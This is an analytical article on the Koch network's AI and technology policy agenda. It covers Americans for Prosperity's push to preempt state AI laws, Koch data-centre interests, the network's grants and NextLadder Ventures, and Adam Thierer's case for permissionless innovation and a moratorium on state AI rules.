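# The Koch network's technology and AI agenda beyond Americans for Prosperity

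## How the Koch network is organised and where Americans for Prosperity fits

The Koch network is a set of American nonprofit organisations that the industrialist Charles Koch founded, controls or regularly funds. They pay for university research, support charities, publish policy studies, lobby legislatures and campaign in elections, mostly in favour of free markets and limited government. The most visible on technology policy is Americans for Prosperity (AFP), an advocacy group that campaigns for federal limits on state laws about artificial intelligence. Others work on the same subject as funders or research institutes, and their connections to Koch vary considerably.

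Koch is chairman and co-chief executive of Koch, Inc., formerly Koch Industries. He has led it since 1967, when it was worth $21 million; its annual revenues have since reached as much as $100 billion, according to InfluenceWatch, a reference site on advocacy groups. Its core businesses are oil refining, pipelines, petrochemicals and natural gas. It also owns Georgia-Pacific, which makes pulp and building products, and Molex, which makes electronic connectors. Koch's brother David, who died in 2019, was his partner in the company and in much of the political work.

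### The 2019 reorganisation

Since 2003 the network has gathered wealthy donors at regular seminars. In 2011 it set up a business league, a kind of tax-exempt trade association, to raise money around those seminars. According to the Center for Media and Democracy, a left-leaning watchdog, the league began as the Association for American Innovation, soon became the Freedom Partners Chamber of Commerce, and has been the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce since 2019.

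The last change of name was part of a wider reorganisation. In May 2019 the donor network, then called the Seminar Network, became Stand Together. It had around 700 donors giving at least $100,000 a year each, according to AllSides' *The Koch network is reorganizing under a new name and with new priorities* (2019), which carries the opening of a Washington Post report. AFP gained the most from the reshuffle. It took over political and policy work from Freedom Partners, and groups aimed at particular voters, such as the LIBRE Initiative for Latinos and Concerned Veterans for America, moved underneath it, as DeSmog's *Stand Together* records. (DeSmog is a news site that investigates fossil-fuel companies and their lobbying.)

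The network spends less on politics than on education and community work. In Stand Together's *Frequently asked questions with Charles Koch and Brian Hooks* (2020), Hooks, its chief executive, said education and community work made up around 70 percent of annual spending. He said about a third went to groups working on public policy, including roughly 10 percent of total spending that went to elections.

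### Control, funding and shared views

Journalists often call an organisation "Koch-backed", which can mean that the network controls it, funds it regularly or shares its views. Control is the legal power to choose an organisation's leaders or direct its work. Regular funding gives a donor leverage, since a grantee may fear losing the next grant, but the grantee's own board still makes the decisions. Two groups that share views may ask for the same law even if neither funds or controls the other.

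The evidence of control is strongest at the centre. Koch founded Stand Together, the umbrella nonprofit, and Hooks, who has written a book with him, chairs it. Many of Koch's advocacy groups name the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce to the tax authorities as their "direct controlling entity", as the Center for Media and Democracy found. Two grant-makers belong to the same core:

- Stand Together Trust, formerly the Charles Koch Institute, pays for applied research and for projects that try out solutions to social problems. Koch founded it, and Stand Together Trust's *Why we exist* describes it as part of Stand Together.
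- The Charles Koch Foundation (CKF) funds universities, research centres and, increasingly, work and skills programmes. Koch is its founder and the chairman of its board.

Both have made grants for technology work to groups outside the core.

AFP belongs in the core too. Hooks calls it "the organization we rely on to improve public policy", and it took over other groups' staff and programmes in a reorganisation, which an independent grantee would be unlikely to do. Its funding also fits this reading. In 2023, $130 million of AFP's $168 million budget, about 77 percent, came through Stand Together, according to Ballotpedia's *Charles Koch*. Stand Together also collects from hundreds of other large donors, so Ballotpedia's description of this as money from the Kochs is somewhat too simple.

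Koch's own contribution has become very large. The Center for Media and Democracy reports that a nonprofit called CCKC4 received corporate stock worth $1.2 billion in 2020, and that another, Believe in People, received $4.3 billion in 2022. Stand Together has confirmed the $4.3 billion figure and presented Believe in People as a new grant-making organisation, but the Center found that it was an existing one under a new name.

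The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia that studies regulation and markets, is further from the centre of the network and is tied to it by funding. Koch helped to start it, and his foundation has given it millions of dollars, as DeSmog notes in *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. Hooks says the scholars the network supports must be free to follow the evidence, and he gives a Mercatus economist, Veronique de Rugy, as an example. His assurance carries limited weight because it comes from a donor talking about its own grantees, but the funding itself does not give Koch a say over any particular paper.

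### The fight over the Cato Institute

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is harder to place within the Koch network. The Koch brothers helped found it with Ed Crane in the 1970s and stayed on as shareholders (Vogel, 2012, *Cato, Koch brothers settle ownership fight*). Nonprofits rarely have shareholders, but Cato's mattered because whoever held most of the shares could decide who ran the institute.

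By 2012 the brothers held half of the shares and Crane a quarter. The remaining quarter had belonged to William Niskanen, a former chairman who died in October 2011, and control of Cato depended on who got it. The Kochs sued, arguing that they had a right to buy Niskanen's shares and that the shares should not simply pass to his widow, according to ABA Journal's *Who Owns the Cato Institute?*. A month later they filed a second suit over what they called a "board-packing scheme" to weaken their influence. Roll Call (2012) reported that Cato's scholars spent months urging Washington's conservative leaders to condemn the brothers.

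The two sides settled in June 2012. Under the terms that Cato's chairman, Robert Levy, set out in *Chairman's Message* (2012), Cato would no longer have shareholders, and its directors would elect their own successors. The new board had sixteen members: the twelve directors from before the dispute, including David Koch; three new Koch nominees; and John Allison, a retired banker who replaced Crane as chief executive that October. The Kochs therefore began with four of the sixteen seats, or five counting Allison, whom Levy described as admired by both camps.

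According to the joint statement quoted by Bloomberg, most of Cato's directors accepted the deal to confirm the institute's independence and to ensure that it "is not viewed as controlled by the Kochs". The new structure supports the claim of independence, because the board elects its own successors and answers to no outside owner, and Koch has had no shares to vote since 2012.

The Cato Institute and Koch share a history and a philosophy. Cato still carries a profile of Koch that lists it among the organisations he founded or helped to start. The terms that Levy described do not prevent Koch's foundations from donating, but a donor has no vote on the board. When Cato and AFP oppose the same state AI bill, that is poor evidence that Koch told them to, because libertarians who have shared a view of regulation since the 1970s would probably oppose it anyway.

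### What AFP asked for in March 2025

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) set out its AI position on March 14, 2025, in comments to the federal office collecting advice for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Energy specialist Faith Burns and technology analyst James Czerniawski signed the comments, titled *AI Action Plan* (2025), which cover their respective fields of electricity and AI law.

Burns and Czerniawski objected to the number of state AI bills. They counted more than 800 proposals to regulate AI in under three months, about 11 a day, and expected over 1,000 by the end of the year. They argued that because AI products cross state lines, different rules in every state would raise compliance costs and stifle competition. They singled out Colorado's broad AI law, which the governor had signed with misgivings, and California's SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models that the governor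 had vetoed. They wrote that such proposals were "couched in fear of the technology", unlike the Clinton administration's hands-off treatment of the early internet. However, they counted bills introduced, and most bills in any legislature die, so the figure measures lawmakers' interest better than the burden on companies.

AFP wanted the White House to push for a moratorium, followed by lasting federal legislation. During this "learning period", Congress and federal regulators would study AI before writing new rules. AFP cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restricted state and local taxes on internet access. Its argument therefore points towards preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, although AFP did not say so explicitly. The House of Representatives attempted preemption in 2025 with a provision that would have overridden state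 and local AI rules for ten years, including some on data centres, but it never became law, as the Center for American Progress Action describes.

On electricity, AFP started from a Goldman Sachs estimate that data centres' demand for power would grow by 160 percent by 2030. It wanted to increase supply rather than limit demand, and blamed permitting rules for holding supply back. Burns and Czerniawski wrote that the United States had licensed and completed only one new reactor in the near half-century since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that Congress had needed to pass a special law to get a gas pipeline finished after almost a decade of reviews and lawsuits. They also suggested leasing federal land to data centres, but cautioned that water is scarce in the West. They mentioned renewables only in passing, as one way some data centres already power themselves.

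When the administration published the plan that July, AFP welcomed it and urged Congress to write it into law (*AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI*, 2025).

### Whether the policy work serves the company

DeSmog's December 2025 investigation considered these comments alongside Koch, Inc.'s investments. Its reporter, Geoff Dembicki, concluded that Koch's political operation was trying to shape an American AI agenda "which could ultimately profit Koch's traditional oil and gas business". Neither AFP nor Koch, Inc. answered DeSmog's request for comment.

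Dembicki pointed to Koch's 2020 partnership with the software company C3 AI, meant to improve operations across Koch's products, and to a $125 million investment that Koch led in the cloud-computing start-up Mesosphere at around the same time. These are fairly weak evidence of a special interest, because a manufacturer that uses AI software gains from good, cheap AI just as any other manufacturer does.

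The data centres matter more. Koch's property arm created a company called Edged with the entrepreneur Jakob Carnemark, and Koch Inc.'s *Koch Real Estate Investments Is Helping Major Tech Companies Meet the Demand* lists projects of 96 megawatts in Chicago, 24 in Kansas City and 168 in Atlanta. *Edged tops out second Aurora data centre in Chicago* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a further 72-megawatt building near Chicago, designed for training and running AI models, was fully leased a year before its planned opening. By August 2026 Edged owned seven American data centres and had six more proposed or in development, according to *Koch Rides the Data Center Boom* (Wiener, 2026). Koch also offers these projects power generated on the customer's own site ("behind-the-meter"), from solar panels with batteries or from natural gas.

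So Koch, Inc. earns money from the kind of building whose permits and power supply AFP wants the government to speed up. AFP's later campaigns have come closer still to this business:

- In February 2026 it signed a letter asking the Senate to remove federal barriers to off-grid power systems, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Off-grid power goes a step beyond behind-the-meter power, which can supplement a grid connection, but a company with experience of the one is well placed to sell the other.
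- It attacked a proposed halt to data-centre building in Maine, in *AFP Slams Maine Legislature for Job-Killing Data Center Moratorium*.
- It opposed a Vermont bill that would have barred data centres from generating power on site with fossil fuels, except as a backup, and would have shielded other electricity customers from their costs.

VPIRG, a campaign group that supported the Vermont bill, called AFP's motives "unbelievably clear, self-interested, profit-driven" in *Why is the Koch's Dark Money Group Trying to Kill Vermont's Data center bill?* The piece showed that Koch had interests the bill could affect, but not that those interests were why AFP objected. Neither Vermont nor Maine is among the states where Wiener places Edged's existing or planned sites, so the argument depends on Koch fearing that other states would copy them, which is possible but is a guess about motive.

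DeSmog's case has the same gap. Dembicki drew on strategy plans, policy documents, company news and comments to government, but he quoted no message in which Koch, Inc. told AFP what to say about AI. The evidence of a general link between the company and the network is better. An archived Seminar Network page, quoted in DeSmog's profile of Stand Together, stated that the board of Koch Industries kept voting to give the network "substantial financial support" and that company executives spent significant time working with its groups. These ties make influence easy, but they don't show that anyone used it on AI policy.

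The March comments offer little support for DeSmog's further claim that the network wants fossil fuels rather than renewables at the centre of AI. Their examples are a reactor and a pipeline, and they contain no attack on wind or solar. Dembicki has stronger evidence in AFP's $20 million campaign for Trump's 2025 tax law, which cut clean-energy tax credits and opened more federal land and water to oil, gas and coal. But support for cutting the credits would also be consistent with Koch's stated opposition to subsidies for every form of energy.

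The network denies the charge of self-interest. Hooks said in 2020 that Stand Together would never back policies that give "special favors to any businesses", including those its donors own. Koch cited his opposition to a border tax proposed in 2017, which he estimated would have raised his company's profits by up to $1 billion a year. If the figure is right, it counts in his favour. But the denial concerns subsidies, tariffs and other favours to particular firms. Faster permits and fewer state AI laws would apply to every company, so AFP can demand them without breaking Hooks's promise, and Koch, Inc. still profits.

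The timing slightly supports the network's account. AFP was attacking President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and Wiener dates the launch of Edged's American business to 2024, though Koch's people must have planned it earlier. Koch may also be leaving the data-centre business. CRE Daily's *AI Surge Fuels Major Data-Center Stake Sales in US* reports that Edged was among several operators that had hired bankers to seek offers by the summer of 2026, and Wiener cites a Bloomberg report of bids as high as $15 billion or more. If a sale goes through and AFP campaigns just as hard for data centres afterwards, the self-interest explanation will look weaker, although Koch would still have natural gas to sell to them.

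## Technology grants and programmes of Stand Together and the Charles Koch Foundation

Stand Together was arguing against AI regulation about four years before Koch, Inc.'s data-centre company began business in the United States. In January 2020 it issued a set of principles for technology companies, which many lawmakers were then criticising over privacy, competition and political advertising. As Brody reported in *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* (2020), a Bloomberg article, Stand Together made requests in four areas:

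- On data, companies should be "responsible stewards" of what they collect, post clear policies on how they use it and be open about problems.
- On speech, they should defend free expression. Jesse Blumenthal, Stand Together's vice president for technology and innovation, praised Facebook for refusing to fact-check political advertisements.
- On encryption, they should resist warrantless surveillance and refuse the government access to encrypted devices. Blumenthal sided with Apple, which was opposing the Trump administration's push for a way into locked iPhones.
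- On regulation, they should push back against new rules, stop seeking special deals and stop using regulation or antitrust cases to hurt competitors. Blumenthal criticised Google for supporting the 2015 net neutrality rules, which governed broadband providers, and called such tactics "just corporate welfare".

Some companies and trade groups wanted the industry to accept light rules on privacy and AI, hoping to avoid heavier ones. Blumenthal rejected these proposals because he thought they conceded too much on important issues. AFP's position in 2025 was a little softer, since its "learning period" would end in federal legislation.

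The principles were voluntary. Stand Together was asking companies to do some of what a privacy law would have required, and it planned to promote the document with advertisements and in conversations with lawmakers.

The early date gives some support to the network's claim that it acts on conviction, but the Koch family already had money in technology. Koch's son Chase was investing in start-ups to diversify the company, and a Stand Together spokesman told Brody that Chase was interested in helping to shape the network's vision on subjects "including tech". His part in both the investments and the policy is a closer connection than most critics of the network have shown for AI.

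### Groups that Google also funded

A month before the principles appeared, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates large technology companies, accused the Koch network of shielding Google. Its report *Google and the Koch Network* identified at least 32 policy groups and universities that had received money from both Google and the Koch network since 2010. At least 22 of them were conservative or libertarian, including the Mercatus Center, the Heritage Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

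The number of shared grantees is weak evidence of an alliance. Two large donors who both give to Washington policy groups will share some grantees by chance, and the Tech Transparency Project offered no comparison with other pairs of donors. Its examples of joint work are better evidence. In 2017 executives of the Charles Koch Institute wrote an article with Engine, a start-up advocacy group that Google also funds, defending internet platforms' legal immunity for what their users post. In September 2019 AFP ran advertisements urging state attorneys general not to "politicize" antitrust investigations of technology companies. Both the article and the advertisements helped Google, whatever the motive. But the Tech Transparency Project conceded that it was less clear what the Kochs gained, and Blumenthal's attack on Google in October 2019 would be odd if Google had hired the network to defend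 it.

Some of the network's technology money also went to groups outside the political right, though at most ten of the 32 shared grantees were neither conservative nor libertarian. One such group was Techdirt, a technology news site known for its coverage of civil liberties. Stand Together Trust's *Technology & Innovation* describes a six-month sponsorship in 2020 for articles on how innovation had helped people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Stand Together Trust and CKF had already supported the site's coverage of free speech.

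Engine received more sustained help. From 2017 Stand Together Trust funded its "Nuts and Bolts" briefings, which bring entrepreneurs to Capitol Hill to explain subjects such as encryption and content moderation to congressional staff. In one session, staff finger-paint to learn how encryption works. According to Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*, the briefings regularly draw more than 100 people from both parties, while most such events draw a couple of dozen. In 2020 the trust began funding research too. Engine's first report found that the average start-up at the earliest funding stage had about $55,000 a month to cover all its costs, and its executive director, Kate Tummarello, warned that a new state or federal regulation could put such companies at risk.

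These grants are hard to read as simply partisan, because libertarians and civil-liberties groups often agree about online speech and surveillance. The grants look much less neutral on regulation. Tummarello's argument about small companies' compliance costs resembles the one AFP later made against state AI laws, and it reached congressional staff of both parties through a group that doesn't carry Koch's name.

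### The university centres at UCLA and Nebraska

CKF's university grants were larger and had broader purposes. In January 2020 the foundation announced $4 million for a new Institute for Technology, Law, and Policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The institute would study the effects of AI, robotics, digital speech and other new technologies, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020). Its first directors were John Villasenor, an electrical engineer and Brookings Institution fellow, and Richard Re, a law professor who had clerked for Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy.

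That September CKF announced $1.3 million for the Governance and Technology Center at the University of Nebraska. The Menard family, of the Menards home-improvement chain, gave a larger sum, $3.5 million over four years. The money was for professorships, visiting scholars, conferences and research. Some of the centre's early work concerned rural internet access and farm technology, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *New center at University of Nebraska will explore the changing relationship* (2020). Gus Hurwitz, the centre's founding director, argued that the law had grown up around technologies that changed slowly, and that programmable ones require lawyers to think differently. That argument could support either fewer rules or faster rulemaking.

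Neither announcement mentions a role for CKF in hiring staff or choosing topics, but a press release would be unlikely to include one. The grant agreements matter more because they set the legal terms. CKF's policy is to publish these agreements for all its major multi-year university grants. Its *Major Grant Agreements* list includes the Nebraska contract but not UCLA's, although the 2020 announcement linked to the UCLA agreement.

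CKF could still influence research by choosing whom to fund, even under a contract that gave it no say. CKF says that before it enters a partnership, it learns about scholars' past research and their plans. A donor who picks people already inclined to its view has little need to direct them afterwards. Most research funders choose grantees this way, and it's compatible with academic freedom, but it makes the findings of a Koch-funded centre weaker evidence that scholars in general agree with Koch.

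### CKF's turn to work and skills

CKF now gives much more prominence to jobs and training. In its review of the past year's partners, the Charles Koch Foundation (2025) put "a better future of work" first and university programmes on liberal ideas second. The review gives no amounts for individual grants, so it is better evidence of what CKF wants to be known for than of its spending.

Many of the projects aim to make employers care less about degrees. SkillsFWD, for example, supports digital records that let people prove their skills to an employer, and its grantees have issued 9.2 million of these records to 192,000 learners since 2023. Education Design Lab works with more than 100 community colleges on short courses, including some in Texas that lead to jobs in data centres. The projects use AI mainly for recruitment. Per Scholas, a training charity, uses software from AdeptID to search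 thousands of former students' résumés for good matches with job openings.

The Charles Koch Foundation's August 2026 essay *How we're thinking about AI and human potential* predicts that AI will not displace workers broadly, and that people will instead move from routine tasks into jobs that depend on judgment, creativity and working with others. It recommends that employers help them by training staff continually and dropping needless degree requirements.

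The essay's main figure does not support this. CKF wrote that the World Economic Forum projects 79 million net new jobs by 2030 from "AI and related technologies". In 2025 the forum forecast 78 million from all the trends it studied, including ageing populations and the move to clean energy. It expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million, a net gain of about 2 million.

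CKF also cited a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, which found that after the launch of ChatGPT, job postings fell by 13 percent in occupations with many structured, repetitive tasks, while demand for more analytical, technical or creative work grew by 20 percent. This evidence is more relevant, but postings measure planned hiring, not employment. The figures also don't show whether the people who lost routine work are getting the creative jobs, and the essay's optimism depends on that.

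The evidence on workers' attitudes is even weaker. CKF reported that 70 percent of graduates from Merit America, a charity that offers free career training, feel positive about AI, and concluded that workers see AI as an opportunity. But people who sign up for career training and finish it are unlikely to be typical of workers. CKF's other source was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on.

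The forecast rests on a claim that machines are "incapable of original thought", which CKF took from a 1953 short story by Roald Dahl and described as still true. This was a poor basis for predicting which jobs are safe, since AI models were already solving open problems in mathematics by August 2026. The essay makes no argument about AI law. Its message that training can handle the disruption suits a network that wants fewer AI rules, though many people who favour regulation also favour training.

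### NextLadder Ventures

Stand Together shares its largest AI project with donors who have little else in common with Koch. In July 2025 it launched NextLadder Ventures with the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group (the philanthropy of the former Microsoft chief Steve Ballmer and his wife Connie), the Valhalla Foundation and the hedge-fund founder John Overdeck. They promised more than $1 billion over 15 years for technology that helps low-income Americans through events such as a job loss, an eviction or a health crisis. NextLadder supports charities and companies, and can make grants, buy shares or lend against future revenue, according to Ballmer Group's *National Philanthropies Join Forces to Advance Economic Mobility and Access to Opportunity* (2025).

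The Koch share of this money is not publicly known, because the funders declined to reveal their individual contributions, the Associated Press reported in *Funders commit USD 1B toward developing AI tools for frontline workers* (2025). The planned board had three independent members alongside representatives of the funders, and any returns were to go into new projects. It would therefore be wrong to call NextLadder a Koch fund or to count the whole billion as the network's spending on AI.

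Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is NextLadder's first AI partner. It committed about $1.5 million a year, partly in Claude credits and partly in time with its experts. Over 15 years that would total $22.5 million, about 2 percent of the fund. The Associated Press noted that researchers who study AI in humanitarian work advise organisations to consider the drawbacks of depending on a single provider. Free credits make that dependence more likely. The researchers also recommend checking tools for bias and for reliability in high-risk settings. Hooks replied that tools which fail frontline workers won't succeed, and that it would be "unacceptable" to deprive struggling people of the latest technology.

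By May 2026 the fund had sped up its plans. NextLadder Ventures (2026) announced that it would spend $1 billion over the next seven years, starting with personal finance, career advice and access to public benefits. Helping people enrol in all the government programmes they qualify for is unexpected for a fund co-founded by a Koch organisation.

The investments announced so far are small:

- SaverLife, a savings charity with more than 780,000 members, received $1 million to expand an AI adviser that coaches people on the basis of their bank transactions. It hopes to reach one million members.
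- Rasa Legal received $1 million in May 2026 for software that helps people clear old criminal records, as Valhalla Foundation's *Updates* records. More than 20 million Americans have records that state law would allow them to clear.
- In June 2026 NextLadder and the DRK Foundation, which backs young social enterprises, opened a joint programme for early-stage groups. DRK Foundation's *The DRK NLV Navigation Technology Initiative* lists housing and benefits among its interests.

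The first two come to 0.2 percent of the promised billion, so it's too early to judge NextLadder by results. None of the three projects involves lobbying on AI law. NextLadder does plan to pay for standards on reliability and privacy in its market, the sort of voluntary safeguard that Stand Together recommended in 2020.

### Money for think tanks that work on AI law

Grants to think tanks bear more directly on AI policy but are harder to trace. Stand Together Trust gave about $132 million to 222 American organisations in 2024, according to its *Form 990* (2025), the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities. CKF spent $67.9 million that year and held assets of $759 million, according to ProPublica's *Charles Koch Foundation*. Both spending totals cover every subject they fund, from schools to criminal justice.

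ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* lists Hooks and Chase Koch among the trust's directors. The Charles Koch Charitable Fund gave the trust $63 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Charles Koch Charitable Fund*. That was about 41 percent of the contributions the trust received.

The public record for individual think tanks is patchy. The two amounts below come from Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a profile on a grants database. The information on the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank with offices in San Francisco and Washington, comes from its own account of its fundraising, FAI (2026).

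| Recipient | Funder in the Koch network | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Stand Together Chamber of Commerce | 2024 | $100,000 | Kindora |
| TechFreedom | Stand Together Chamber of Commerce | 2023 | $40,000 | Kindora |
| Mercatus Center | CKF | 2025 | Not stated | Charles Koch Foundation |
| FAI | Stand Together Trust | 2025 | Not stated | FAI |

Recent grants to the Cato Institute and to the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, remain unconfirmed. That doesn't mean there were none.

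FAI is unlikely to depend on Koch funding. It names Stand Together Trust as a core supporter, alongside the Hewlett and Knight foundations, but its revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to around $20 million in 2025, when it had more than 150 donors. A grant of $1 million, about seven times the average gift, would have been about 5 percent of its 2025 revenue. Industry and venture capital provided 31 percent of its funding.

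Stand Together Trust's award letters forbid grantees to use the money for lobbying or political purposes. Grantees can still spend it on policy research and educational briefings, and a grant that covers a think tank's research frees other money for whatever lobbying the law permits.

The R Street and TechFreedom grants were for general support, so neither group had to spend the money on AI. The donor's main leverage with such a grant is deciding whether to renew it.

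## AI regulation research at Mercatus and Cato, and Adam Thierer's permissionless innovation

The Mercatus Center, which Koch's foundation has helped fund, published Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014 and an expanded edition in 2016. Thierer worked at Mercatus then and is now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that has also taken Koch network money. Writers on AI policy still use the book's title to mean a hands-off approach, and in 2024 Thierer proposed that Congress apply a version of that approach to AI.

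### Allowing innovation by default

Thierer began with what he called the "permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He described two answers. Under the precautionary principle, as he defined it, governments restrict an innovation until its developers can prove that it will not harm people, institutions or established norms. Under permissionless innovation, governments allow new technologies by default and people deal with problems as they appear. Officials who want to act earlier need "a compelling case" that the invention will do serious harm.

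This definition describes the most demanding form of precaution. Hardly any developer could prove that a product will never harm anyone, so a reader who accepts the definition will almost certainly reject the principle. Many real safety rules require much less, such as a test against a published standard.

Thierer placed the burden of proof on those who favour early controls, and wanted them to justify each one with a rigorous cost-benefit analysis. His main reason was that people learn what a technology does by using it. He argued that rules written for imagined worst cases stop that learning and leave in place old hazards that the new technology might have reduced. He also thought that humans adapt well to change and that most "technopanics", his word for waves of public alarm about new media and devices, pass with time.

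One of Thierer's examples was the genetic-testing company 23andMe. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered it to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit. The order deprived customers of a cheap way to learn about themselves. Regulators intervene in such cases because a customer who trusts a wrong result could make a bad medical decision.

When problems did appear, Thierer preferred education, social pressure, self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law, especially the common law, under which injured people can sue. He said this approach left a role for government and was not meant to protect corporate profits.

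### When precaution may make sense

Readers of the first edition mostly asked Thierer when governments should act early. In 2016 he answered that precaution might make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible (physical rather than psychological), immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He called this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle" and gave limits on owning uranium and bazookas as examples.

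It isn't clear whether a harm must meet all five conditions. Thierer's main statement of the rule joins four of them and omits probability, which appears only in his accompanying table. A few pages later he wrote of "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes", as if one might be enough. The bazooka example also suggests a loose reading, because governments restrict bazookas for the great damage they could do, even though most owners would probably never fire one at anybody.

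The table below applies the conditions to two cases that Thierer did not discuss in the book. One is software that screens job applicants and may discriminate. The other is a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) that can help people carry out cyberattacks.

| Condition | Hiring algorithm | Frontier model that can assist cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Plausible across thousands of applicants | Unknown for a major attack |
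| Tangible | Lost income, but no physical injury | Yes, if an attack disables a hospital or power grid |
| Immediate | Yes | The capability exists now, but the timing of an attack is unknown |
| Irreversible | Partly, since courts can award compensation | Partly, since victims can restore systems but can't recall stolen data |
| Catastrophic | No | Possibly |

Thierer's rule would leave the hiring algorithm to civil rights law because the harm is not catastrophic. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead put duties on companies that use AI in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court blocked enforcement. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026).

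Thierer's rule gives a clear answer, but it may be a poor one. Applicants rejected by software may never learn why, which makes it hard for them to sue. Thierer could address this by requiring employers to disclose their use of AI, and his later proposals leave room for transparency measures. By design, his rule also never singles out a modest harm to a great many people, no matter how certain that harm is.

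It is unclear whether the frontier model meets the conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version, Fable 5, which find software vulnerabilities with minimal prompting (Bailey, 2026, *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*). Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants the government to vet such models before release, but he conceded that the catastrophic effects were "still theoretical", although the capabilities were not (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*).

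So the harm could be catastrophic, but nobody can show that it is highly probable. Bailey went further and wrote that the United States has no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk. Requiring all five conditions would mean leaving the model unrestricted, although the bazooka example supports restricting it. Benefit-cost analysis doesn't resolve this conflict either, because defenders use the same skill to find and repair flaws, and a delay would slow their work.

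### Evidence that comes too late

The main objection to Thierer's test is that trial and error depends on people being able to correct their errors. If a harm is irreversible, a government that waits until it is both probable and immediate may act too late to prevent it. The objection applies most strongly to the worst harms.

Requiring a high probability of harm can also conflict with the benefit-cost analysis that Thierer recommends. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion, twice that of a certain loss of $5 billion, so the unlikely disaster would count as worse under that analysis. Yet his table puts "highly improbable" harms among those for which precaution generally makes no sense.

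Thierer partly anticipated the objection. He wrote that policymakers must weigh often limited evidence and decide whether the potential downsides are so catastrophic that experiments cannot continue. That allows action before anyone has proof, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for high probability. He also replied that precaution carries its own risks, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued that it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by taking steps that create another.

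In his AI papers, Thierer relied mainly on this second reply and gave it a geopolitical form, arguing that heavy regulation could weaken national security and cause the United States to lose its lead over China. He also wrote that regulators should look at what AI systems do rather than how developers build them, and that existing law would cover any harm. He did not apply the book's conditions to frontier models in either his 2024 proposal for a moratorium or his 2025 comments to Congress.

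The argument about China is strong against rules that would slow American developers considerably, but much weaker against duties that take little effort to meet, such as reporting a dangerous capability. Existing law is a weak answer to the objection because courts mostly act after the damage is done.

In 2024, Thierer dismissed many AI bills as the product of "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots," a view that has also held up poorly on cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI changed their position after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026.

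### The learning period moratorium

Thierer proposed his moratorium in May 2024, in a post for the R Street Institute. During a "learning period", Congress would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also override state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply, and states would keep authority over some traditional fields, including education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer expected the pause to help small companies and open-source developers most, and to give officials time to find out which problems needed new rules.

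Thierer offered two main precedents for a pause on AI rules. One was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which AFP later cited too. The other was the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which limited federal regulation of the new human spaceflight business. Both were much narrower than an AI pause, since AI touches almost every field, as he acknowledged. Judging by these two laws, such pauses tend to last. Congress made the 1998 measure permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight measure runs until 2028.

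In April 2025 Thierer took the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, in comments titled *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He preferred that Congress override state barriers to AI commerce outright, but he doubted that lawmakers could agree on a national framework, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative. At a minimum, he wrote, it should stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, as California had tried to do with SB 1047. He also wanted Congress to consider extending it to "AI discrimination" laws like Colorado's.

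On May 9, 2025, the legal site Lawfare published *1,000 AI Bills*, in which Thierer and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued for preemption. That month Thierer testified to a House subcommittee that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates (Thierer, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*).

By then the House had its own version, the ten-year provision, in President Trump's main budget bill. Thierer had asked for limits on federal, state and local rules, but the House provision applied only to states and their subdivisions, such as cities and counties, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Federal agencies could still have regulated AI. Thierer had also not specified a number of years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July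 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

The dates are consistent with Thierer having influenced the House but don't establish it, because other groups were asking for similar things. In his April comments, Thierer quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had argued in February that start-ups could not cope with differing state laws. If the drafters did borrow from him, they left out the federal half of his plan.

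### Whether a moratorium stops useful experiments

Critics of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general (Gundani, 2025). Many opponents called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different rules for others to learn from. A Fox News opinion article cited Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and Utah, which requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* added that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already operate under local rules.

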